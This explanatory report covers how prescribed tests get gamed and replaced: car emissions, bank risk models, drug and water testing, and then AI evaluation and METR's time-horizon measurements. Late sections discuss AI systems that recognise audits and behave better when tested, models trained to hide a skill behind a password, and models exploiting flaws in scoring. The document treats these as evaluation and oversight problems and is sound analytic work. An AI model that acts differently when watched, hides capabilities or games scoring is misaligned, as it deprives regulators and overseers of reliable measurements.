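Before the order, members of Congress had proposed two very different ways of controlling statistical methods. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced H.R. 4907 in August 2025 after President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to The Census Project's analysis, *Statistical Agency Integrity and Independence Act*, the bill would give the heads of four statistical agencies, including the Census Bureau, six-year terms and "final and unencumbered authority" over their agencies' methods. The president could remove them only for cause. The bill had four cosponsors, all Democrats, when The Census Project analysed it in 2026.

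H.R. 4907 would establish who decides on statistical methods, but not which methods they must use. Under such a law, the Commerce Secretary probably could not have imposed the noise ban on the Census Bureau, though the Bureau of Economic Analysis is not among the four agencies the bill covers. In 1991, the decision whether to adjust the census would have belonged to Barbara Bryant, the Census Bureau's director, rather than Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher. But agency heads would also control partly political choices, such as the value of ε, and voters would have little power to hold them accountable. The bill also leaves section 195 in place, so a court might have to decide whether a director's final authority over methods extended to sampling for apportionment.

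The House spending bill for the Commerce Department in fiscal year 2026 took the opposite approach. Section 605 would have barred the Census Bureau from trying to contact anyone more than twice for any survey. Anyone could check whether the Bureau had obeyed. But the American Statistical Association objected, in a letter quoted in The Census Project's *Statisticians Warn House Bill Provision Would Drive up Census Costs*, that the people who answer late are the ones who most resemble those who never answer. They include many renters, rural families and people on low incomes. When the pandemic cut back fieldwork in 2020, the American Community Survey's results overrepresented richer households so much that the Bureau labelled them experimental.

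The association acknowledged research showing that extreme follow-up brings diminishing returns, so some limit might be sensible. But the same research found that early and middle-stage efforts are critical to reducing bias, and a limit of two attempts would cut some of those efforts. If "any survey" included the census, for which the Bureau has made up to six attempts, the Bureau would have to impute data for many more addresses.

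### How quickly an order can change a method

The noise ban needed only one signature, whereas a veto stopped Congress from strengthening the sampling ban in 1997, and an ordinary agency rule would have had to go through notice and comment. That speed would be useful if a method turned out to be dangerous, but it also meant that nobody outside the government could point out problems beforehand. Two months after the order, the Bureau was still looking for a way to publish its main annual survey.

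A new secretary could revoke the order just as quickly, possibly before the 2030 census, but the Bureau could not replace its privacy system that fast. It had planned to finish designing the system and building a prototype by the end of a dress rehearsal in 2028. The next president will take office in January 2029, a little over 14 months before census day. By then, the Bureau might have a system built for coarsening and a noise-based one that staff had stopped developing in 2026.

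Some consequences would outlast any reversal. If the 2030 census does not ask about race, a later order cannot supply the answers. And once the Bureau has published figures that identify people, it cannot protect them by adding noise later.

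## How car emissions tests and bank risk models were gamed

People do not change themselves to suit the way a census counts them, but a company whose product must pass a test can change the product, or the way it runs the test, to improve the result. Europe's carmakers did this under a test that the law prescribed in detail. Evidence suggests that large banks did something similar under rules that let them measure risk with their own models.

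### Europe's laboratory driving cycle

A carmaker needs official approval to sell a new model in the European Union, which includes a laboratory emissions test. Until 2017 the prescribed test was the New European Driving Cycle. With the car's wheels on rollers, a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. The schedule lasted just under 20 minutes and had four identical rounds of slow city driving and one faster stretch. In the city rounds, the driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. Gardner Business Media's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* lists other unrealistic conditions that the rules allowed, including a start at 85°F (29°C) and a test weight below normal.

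The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, compared the official results with fuel-card records, magazine road tests and other data from real driving. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) expresses the gap between the two as a percentage of the official figure, so a car that officially emits 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre but emits 142 in real driving has a gap of 42 percent. The percentage is the same for fuel use, which is proportional to carbon dioxide emissions.

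The gap between test and real-world fuel consumption was 8 percent in 2001. By 2016 it had reached a record 42 percent, according to Carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens*. A separate scholarly review, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, put the gap at 30 to 40 percent and found that it kept growing.

Some gap is expected because real traffic uses more fuel than a gentle test. The growth in the gap suggests gaming, since drivers did not become a third more wasteful in 15 years. The official average for new cars fell by about 30 percent over that period, from roughly 170 to 118 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Adding the gap for the first and last years gives real-world averages of about 184 and 168 grams, a fall of only 9 percent.

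Carmakers had good reason to want low official emissions figures. From 2012 the EU fined those whose new cars exceeded an average emissions target, and many countries taxed cars according to the official figure. But ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) did not accuse them of wrongdoing. The test cycle was not designed to measure average fuel use, and the companies appeared to be using "permitted flexibilities". An inspector who checked only whether they had followed the procedure might therefore have found nothing wrong.

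### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Its diesel scandal came to light in the United States, where cars also had to pass a prescribed laboratory test, and concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The engine software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During the laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers but nobody steers, and the speeds follow a published schedule. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

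The ICCT helped expose this almost by accident when it commissioned a West Virginia University study, hoping to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean under the stricter American limits. In 2013 the researchers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagen results.

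The road measurements did not show why the cars emitted too much, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulators and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the excess emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to detect the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

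Regulators could punish Volkswagen even though its cars had passed the prescribed test, because US law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. That ban is a standard because it covers how a car behaves outside the laboratory without prescribing how to check. Without it, Volkswagen could have argued that the law required only passing the test.

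### New tests for European cars

In September 2017 the EU began to phase in a longer and faster laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. It became compulsory for all new cars a year later, according to Auto Express' *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows*. In 2015 the ICCT had forecast that the gap between official and real-world fuel use would reach about 50 percent by 2020 under the old cycle, and expected the new cycle to halve that gap. But ICCT (2017) warned that the procedure was "not a silver bullet".

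The EU added a test on public roads for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. A tester attaches portable instruments to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, in the country and on motorways. The car's software cannot easily recognise the test because the route, weather and traffic change each time.

Road results also vary more, so the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged this allowance, and in 2018 an EU court annulled it, holding that the European Commission had in effect relaxed a limit that only the legislature could change. A higher court overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue. The law's numerical limit made sense only with the old test, so even an improvement in the test could be challenged in court.

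Under the old system, the manufacturer supplied the test car and could prepare it to do well. The ICCT had asked for checks on randomly selected production cars. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test cars already on the market. The Commission can also test them and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

New cars also carry meters that record how much fuel they burn. ICCT's *On the Way to ‘Real-World’ CO2 Values?* (2026) uses readings from about 8 million cars to study the gap under the new cycle. Earlier results suggest that the gap shrank and then began to grow again. An ICCT study of German cars put it at about 8 percent for 2018 and 14 percent for 2022, while the Commission, using meter readings, found about 20 percent for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021. Because the meters run all the time, there is no separate test for the car to detect, but they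 do not measure nitrogen oxides.

### How Basel II let banks estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions agree on minimum amounts through the Basel Committee, and each jurisdiction then writes them into its own law. Under the committee's first agreement, in 1988, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however sound the company was. Banks could therefore lend to riskier companies at higher interest without holding more capital.

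Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks replace this flat charge with one based on their own models. The bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Regulators fixed the formula that converted this probability into a risk weight, and the bank had to hold capital equal to 8 percent of the loan multiplied by this weight. For the median German loan, the estimated probability was 0.38 percent and the weight about 65 percent, so the bank needed €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending instead of €8.

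Basel II did more than set a standard for banks' risk models. A bank had to convince its supervisor that its model measured risk well and that the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and it had to validate the model every year. Basel II was therefore close to an equivalence route, except that the approved method belonged to the bank it was meant to constrain.

### What happened at German banks

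*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the banks' estimates of default risk with later defaults, using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, only 45 adopted the new approach, mostly very large ones that could afford the cost. These banks moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved each model. In the meantime they estimated default risk for all these loans, but an estimate affected how much capital the bank needed only once the loan had been moved.

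| Average, 2008–2012 | Loans still under the flat charge | Loans under the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability the bank reported | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks overestimated the risk slightly where the estimate did not affect their capital, and underestimated it where a low estimate saved them money.

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates that counted towards capital were 22 to 29 percent lower. Correcting them would raise the capital requirement for the median loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

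The researchers calculated that banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital across all the model-based loans, or 76 percent more for the unsecured part, if their requirements had been based on actual default rates instead of the probabilities they reported. Most of the shortfall comes from the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, which defaulted almost nine times as often as predicted. The total may be too high, because sorting loans by predicted risk puts both honest and self-serving underestimates in the safest group. The comparison of two banks lending to the same company avoids this problem.

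Several findings suggest that incentives influenced the banks' estimates. Banks with less spare capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same company in the same year. Incompetent modelling is an unlikely explanation, because approved models were better at predicting which borrowers would default than models still awaiting approval. A model can therefore get better at ranking borrowers while its estimates are too low overall.

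The banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. They did not cut their estimates for existing loans when approval came, and supervisors would have noticed such a cut.

The low estimates may have a more innocent explanation. Companies may tend to borrow from whichever bank's model gives them the lowest risk estimate, so new loans would come with low estimates even if every bank were honest. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. The researchers had interest rates for only a small part of the sample and had to infer them from company accounts, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Whatever their motives, the banks held less capital than the rules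 intended.

The study does not weigh that cost against benefits such as extra lending, and it does not accuse the banks of fraud. Its authors also doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to those too.

### The limit on what models can save

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III, which keeps internal models but restricts them. Banks may not enter a default probability below a set minimum, and they have less choice in how to estimate it. There is also an output floor, which compares the models' total with the total from the standard method. Once it applies in full, a bank must use:

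risk-weighted assets = the larger of the model total and 0.725 × the standard total

Suppose the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion and the bank's own models put them at €50 billion. The bank must use €72.5 billion, so its minimum capital is €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion, and lowering its estimates further would not reduce that requirement. It must hold the extra €1.8 billion even if its loans really are as safe as its models estimate. A bank whose models give €80 billion can still reduce its capital requirement by lowering that figure to €72.5 billion.

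The floor was in effect in about 80 percent of the 27 jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, according to the Basel Committee (2025). The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) says about 75 percent have adopted the whole package or will soon. The EU began phasing in the floor in January 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030.

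The United States may go further. It already makes its largest banks calculate capital both ways and meet the stricter requirement. In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed a single calculation that would eliminate the current approaches based on banks' internal models (Orrick, 2026). Banks could still use models for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, with a standard method to fall back on (OCC, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026).

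Standard formulas leave some room for gaming, and they need not be strict. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) says that under a proposed rule, a company loan would get a risk weight of 65 percent if the bank's own rating system classed the borrower as investment grade. The current standard method gives such a loan a weight of 100 percent. A bank would so gain by rating a doubtful borrower just above the investment-grade threshold. The agencies expect the proposal and related changes to lower the largest banks' main capital requirement by about 4.8 percent.

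### A test that the product can recognise

A short formula shows how far a product can distort a test that it recognises. Suppose it fails in a share p of real cases. It recognises a test case with probability d, and when it does, it fails less often by a fraction e. A recognised case then fails with probability p(1 − e) and an unrecognised one with probability p, so the measured failure rate is:

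d × p(1 − e) + (1 − d) × p = p(1 − de)

Suppose the true failure rate is 5 percent, a system recognises 80 percent of tests (d = 0.8), and it avoids 90 percent of its usual failures in those tests (e = 0.9). The measured rate is then 5 × (1 − 0.72) = 1.4 percent. A regulator who knew d and e could divide 1.4 by 0.28 to recover the true rate, but can't learn either value from the test. The formula also works for average emissions. A car that always recognises the test and emits 40 times as much on the road as in the test has d = 1 and e = 0.975.

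deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, applies this model to AI systems, some of which can also recognise tests. In his example the system fails in 6 percent of real cases and the rules allow 5. An auditor tries 400 cases and certifies the system if no more than 11 fail. If it never recognises the audit, it wrongly passes 0.2 percent of the time. If it recognises every case and then fails 60 percent less often, it passes 74 percent of the time. A larger audit would make a wrong pass more likely, because the measured rate would be 2.4 percent and extra cases would only confirm that this is below 5.

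### Drawing audit cases secretly from real use

deVadoss proposes to audit the system on its ordinary work. Before a period of use begins, an auditor randomly chooses which of the coming cases to examine, perhaps the 12th, the 85th and so on. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the list without revealing it. The system then handles every case as usual. Afterwards the auditor reveals the list, and an independent judge decides which of the chosen cases failed.

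Since the system cannot detect which cases are on the list, it can do well on them only by doing well in general. The commitment also stops the auditor from choosing cases after seeing the results. In the 6 percent example, the chance of a wrong pass stays at 0.2 percent however good the system is at detecting ordinary tests.

deVadoss tested this only on simulated systems with assumed failure rates, not on any AI model, so his figures show what follows from those assumptions. Someone must also be able to judge afterwards whether each case failed, without the system noticing at the time. If the company controls the judging, it can corrupt the result, and deVadoss offers no statistical remedy for that.

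Checking can also require a large sample. Suppose a system fails 15 percent of the time for a group that makes up 1 percent of its cases, and 2 percent of the time for everyone else. A random audit of 400 cases would include about four from that group, and the system would pass the audit 85 percent of the time. To guarantee an acceptable failure rate for the group, the auditor would need about 31,200 cases.

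This kind of audit also cannot screen a model before release, because it relies on cases from real use. It is therefore a poor fit for dangers such as biological weapons, where the problem must be found before a failure occurs.

### Predictability and control

Volkswagen's software worked because the company could predict the test. Secret tests would have done little to stop the German banks, because they produced the measurements themselves. In another of deVadoss's simulations, which is closer to the banks' situation, a company tells the auditor what mix of cases its system will face, and the auditor samples from that mix. Companies that faced no penalty for a false answer declared too many easy cases, and the chance of wrongly certifying a system with too high a failure rate rose from 0.2 to 46 percent. A large enough penalty, based on the mix that later occurred, brought that chance back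 to about 0.2 percent, although some companies still misreported the mix slightly.

Varying the conditions, as the European road tests do, makes a test harder to predict. But when a company controls the test, someone else has to compare the result with a benchmark the company did not choose, such as later loan defaults or the output of a standard formula.

The two weaknesses overlap. Carmakers supplied their own test cars, so they too had some control over the tests. Banks knew the formula that turned default probabilities into capital requirements, and they underestimated risk most for the safest-looking borrowers, where a slightly lower estimate saved the most capital. Both kinds of check also depend on what the regulator can see. California's regulators could retest Volkswagen's cars in their own laboratory, whereas German supervisors examined hundreds of bank models one at a time and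 did not see the interest rates the banks charged.

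## How animal tests and water tests written into law can be replaced

The EU replaced its old driving cycle by writing a new one into law. American law offers two other ways to replace an official method. In drug testing, Congress removed the statute's reference to animal tests and let regulators decide what else to accept. Water law still lists the methods that companies must use, but anyone can apply to add a better one.

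### What drug law said about animals

In 1937 an American company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the product on animals or people, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to send the government its safety investigations before selling a new drug. Officials could block the sale if those investigations lacked "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", according to a copy of the Act posted by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018). This was a standard, and it became more demanding as science improved. Officials could also suspend a drug already on sale if "tests by new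 methods" showed it was unsafe. The drug-safety section did not mention animals. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history published by the agency, explains that the FDA could ask for animal studies in its review, but companies did not have to do them before trying a drug on people.

The same Act did prescribe methods for the narrower purpose of checking the strength and purity of drugs listed in an official handbook. Laboratories had to use the handbook's own tests. If the government judged a test inadequate, it had to tell the body that revised the handbook. If that body did not fix the test "within a reasonable time", the government had to issue its own.

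Animal tests entered the safety provisions after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* let the government make human trials conditional on reports of "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)". Regulations "may, within the discretion of the Secretary" impose this condition, so Congress allowed the FDA to require animal tests but did not order it to. The FDA's own regulation on applications to start human trials later called for studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro", meaning outside a living body. Read literally, this wording would have let a company rely on cell tests alone.

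Few companies could count on that reading. For decades, the FDA expected animal tests before the first human trials, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Congress, FDA advance policies to phase out animal testing*. A typical programme for a monoclonal antibody, a common type of biological drug, uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). That is up to $7.2 million for the animals alone.

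### What the 2022 Act changed

By 2022 companies had other tools, including computer models and organ chips, small devices that keep human cells alive in a setting resembling an organ. The *FDA Modernization Act 2.0*, which Congress passed that December as part of a spending law, replaced "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" with "nonclinical tests". The new term covers tests on cells, chemical tests, computer simulations and tests on live animals, so animal tests remain legal and the FDA can still ask for them.

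People on both sides of the animal-testing debate disagree about how much the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 mattered. Animal Wellness Action, a campaign group, celebrated the end of a mandate in *Congress Eliminates 1930s Animal-Testing Requirement*. Critser (2023), in *FDA Modernization Act 2.0*, says more cautiously that people had interpreted the old wording as a requirement. EARA, an association that supports animal research, calls the change "a bureaucratic tidying up" in its own *FDA Modernization Act 2.0*, since companies could already use other methods. NABR, an American research-industry group, says the Act may not materially change drug approval, and cites an FDA spokesperson who said that it did not change the regulatory process.

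The campaigners have the history wrong, because no law of the 1930s required these tests. The industry groups are closer to the truth about the statute itself. But a company that left out the animal study would have risked months of delay if a reviewer did not read "including tests on animals" loosely. The wording probably made companies cautious more than it compelled them to run the tests.

The FDA's later actions also suggest that agency practice was the larger obstacle. Its regulations still referred to animal tests for nearly four years after the Act. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies and other drugs, using computer models and lab-grown human tissue. It offered a "streamlined review" to companies with strong non-animal data, but RAPS's *FDA seeks to reduce animal testing requirements* reports that the health department, when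 asked what that meant, did not answer before publication. A year later, the FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reported that the agency had eliminated unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies and made it easier to replace cancer studies that use over 1,000 animals per product. The FDA made these changes through its own policies, and nothing in the 1962 wording had required studies of that length or size.

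On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule replacing "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. It said the rule would not change evidentiary standards. According to Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026), the public can comment until 7 December. The FDA will withdraw the rule if it receives significant adverse comments. Otherwise, the rule can take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest. The House and Senate have each passed a version of a further bill that would make the change compulsory, but they have not agreed on one text. The House version, *FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, would give the agency a year to act.

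### How a new drug test earns acceptance

Removing a method's name from the law does not settle what an alternative method has to prove. Draft guidance that the FDA published in March 2026 treats a method as fit for purpose if it helps the agency's drug reviewers make regulatory decisions, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*. This standard lets reviewers accept a method for one narrow question, such as a kind of toxicity that animals do not share with people. However, the developer of a new method cannot know in advance what result will be good enough.

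One example of such evidence is the company Emulate's test of its liver chip on 27 drugs whose effects on the human liver were already known. The chip flagged 87 percent of the harmful drugs and none of the safe ones. With so few drugs, one more miss would have lowered the 87 percent by at least 3.7 points. As of October 2026, the FDA had still not formally qualified the chip.

The comparison with human outcomes matters more than the score. Suppose an animal test is right about 70 drugs out of 100 and a new method is right about all 100. The two methods agree on only 70 drugs, so a regulator who treated the animal results as correct would conclude that the perfect method was wrong 30 percent of the time. Rise for Animals complains of a similar double standard, because new methods must pass a validation that animal tests never had to. The raw census count had the same advantage over the adjusted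 count in 1991.

Human outcomes are a better reference, but the record of them is incomplete. Most drugs that looked dangerous in animals were never given to people, so nobody knows how many of those warnings were false alarms. The drugs known to have harmed people are largely ones that animal tests missed, so judging the tests by that record makes them look worse than they are.

### How water law adds a method to its list

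Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river, and it usually measures its own discharge and reports the results. Like the German banks, it would have a reason to choose whichever method gave the lowest figure. Section 304(h) of the Act therefore requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish test procedures. The EPA issued its first list in 1973, and the current one is Part 136 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Permit holders must normally use a listed method for any pollutant the list covers, though they can often choose among several.

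The inventor of a better method, often an instrument maker, can apply to the EPA for nationwide approval. The application must describe the method, cite studies showing that it works on discharges from the relevant industries, and include data comparing its performance with that of the listed reference method. An EPA coordinator reviews the application, asks for more data if necessary, and decides whether to recommend approval. If the coordinator recommends it, the agency's regional offices can let individual dischargers use the method while nationwide approval is pending. The EPA then proposes to add the method to the list, publishes the supporting data, takes public comments and issues a final rule. A discharger that wants the method only for its own site can apply to a regional office instead.

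To compare two methods side by side, a laboratory splits each water sample and tests one part with each method. Suppose it does this with ten samples containing ammonia. The new method's results are 0.1 milligrams per litre higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference is then about −0.1 to 0.3. If the regulator decided beforehand to tolerate a difference of up to 0.5, the new method passes.

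If only three samples had given the same average and spread, the interval would have run from about −0.65 to 0.85 and the method would have failed. Under a rule that required only no statistically significant difference, it would have passed both times, so an applicant could improve its chances by collecting less data. An equivalence route needs a tolerance fixed in advance.

Chemists can also check a new method without relying on the old one, by adding a known amount of the substance being measured, called a spike, and seeing how much of it the method recovers. If a sample reads 2.0 milligrams per litre before a spike of 4.0 and 5.9 after it, the method has recovered 3.9 of the 4.0, or about 98 percent.

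### Replacing the test for oil and grease

Some pollutants have no such independent value. To measure oil and grease, a laboratory shakes the water with a solvent, separates and evaporates the solvent, and weighs what is left. For years the listed solvent was CFC-113, an ozone-depleting chemical that the United States stopped producing for most uses at the end of 1995. After studying substitutes, the EPA proposed a method using hexane in January 1996 and approved it in May 1999. It withdrew the CFC-113 methods only in March 2007.

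The EPA wanted this change, and an international treaty added pressure for it. It was still difficult, partly because "oil and grease" means whatever the solvent dissolves, so changing the solvent slightly changes what is measured. A chemist can add a known weight of one particular oil and see how much is recovered, but the amount of oil and grease in a real discharge has no true value independent of the method. The EPA's regulations call such a pollutant a method-defined analyte, and they give laboratories far less freedom to modify the methods for it than for other pollutants. The comparison could therefore show only that hexane gave results close to those of the old solvent. Regulators had also written permit limits with the old solvent in mind, so a change of method could put a discharger over its limit even if the water stayed the same.

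### What an equivalence route needs

The drug and water cases suggest that a workable process for replacing a legally required test needs either an independent reference value or an agreed way to compare the new method with the old one. It also needs a judge who can assess the evidence. The EPA's chemists can critically assess an application for an ammonia test, but the FDA's reviewers have to judge liver chips and computer models that differ from one another far more than two ammonia tests do.

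Both regulators need a deadline. The EPA's rules set no date for adding a method to the list, and the 2022 drug law did not tell the FDA to rewrite its regulations at all. The law must also specify what happens when a regulator misses its deadline. In 1938 Congress let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless officials extended the wait, to at most 180 days in total. In 1962 it reversed that default, so that no new drug could go on sale without approval.

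Another way to save time is to move the list of methods out of the regulations. In February 2026 the FDA did this for the laboratory methods it uses in enforcement, according to PRIA's *FDA Dumps Rigid Methods Rule to Streamline Enforcement Testing*. The agency now names its preferred methods in documents that it can update more often. But each change gets less public scrutiny, as with the Commerce Department's noise ban.

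### Whether AI evaluation has these things

Most tests of dangerous AI abilities resemble the oil and grease test more than the ammonia test, because a model's score has no true value independent of the method used to measure it. A regulator that replaced one biology test with another would also have to reset the permitted score.

For many dangers, testers also can't get a reference measurement. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon with a model's help and count how many succeed. Testers use harmless stand-in tasks instead, but they can't check how well success on those tasks predicts success at building a weapon. Tests of a model's ability to escape human control have the same problem, because validating them would require a model to actually escape.

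An agreed comparison is more realistic, because ability tests mostly err by missing abilities that a model has. A model that breaks into a practice computer system has the ability to do so, provided the answer was not in its training data, but a model that fails may just have been given poor prompts or tools. A regulator could therefore run the old and new tests on the same set of models and accept the new test if it finds nearly every ability that the old one found, and preferably some that the old one missed. Testers could also imitate a spiked sample by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether the new test uncovers the skill without the password. A deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody knows about, so this check could supplement the comparison between tests but not replace it.

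Finding a competent judge is harder, because the developers have most of the expertise and gain if the regulator accepts a lenient test. A regulator that could only read the application would be in much the same position as the German bank supervisors. The regulator would need staff or independent evaluators with enough access to the models to run both tests themselves.

The EPA took three years to approve the hexane method, which is far too long for frontier AI, where developers release new models every few months. But automatic approval after a short deadline would be dangerous if the new test was weaker. A safer default is to make the developer run both the old and new tests until the regulator decides. Similarly, the FDA already encourages companies to submit non-animal data alongside the traditional animal data, according to JD Supra's *FDA Announces Plan to Phase Out Animal Testing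 Requirement* (2025). Running both tests costs more than switching at once, which a presumption of conformity would allow, but it would give the regulator the evidence it needs to decide, in the form of paired results from every new model.

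## How fast METR's time-horizon test has aged

How quickly a regulator would need to replace an AI test depends on how fast the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, has one of the best records of their progress. Since March 2025 it has published estimates of the length of the tasks each model can complete, and it has already had to extend its test twice to keep up.

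### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

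METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate the average. The 2025 study drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

The model then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try out prompts and tools on a small practice set, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results.

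Models pass most short tasks and few long ones, so METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half whatever b is. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. With that b, a model with a 50-minute horizon would pass 80 percent of ten-minute tasks, 20 percent of tasks that take just over four hours, and about one in eight of those that take eight hours.

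The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes under METR's original task set. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time and failed another third every time.

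### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models going back to 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. If that continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress was faster than that. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test was nearly saturated, meaning that models passed almost everything in it. It had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least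 some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, they would reach 167 hours around September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the original projection.

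The 27-hour figure is lower than the earlier figures imply. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months would give about 68 hours by November. The February estimate may have been too high, which its wide interval allows, or the new tasks may be harder for a model than old tasks of the same length.

The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours,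 though both are tenfold increases.

A law that set a limit in hours would therefore depend on the least reliable part of the measurement. If the limit were ten hours and a model's measured time horizon were 12, the true figure could be from about 5 to 28 hours because of timing error alone. The developer's lawyers could also ask whose hours the law meant, because when METR timed people on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

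### How long a fixed task set would last

Suppose a law names a task set whose longest task takes 16 hours, at a time when the best models have a one-hour horizon. Once their horizon reaches 16 hours, they pass most of the shorter tasks, and the few near the top of the range are not enough to tell a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one. If L is the longest task, h the horizon when the law passes and D the doubling time, the useful life of the set is roughly:

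D × log₂(L / h)

Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, which is 28 months at the seven-month pace and about 14 months at the 3.6-month pace. METR issued its 16-hour warning just under 14 months after publishing its method in March 2025, even though it had roughly doubled the number of long tasks in the meantime.

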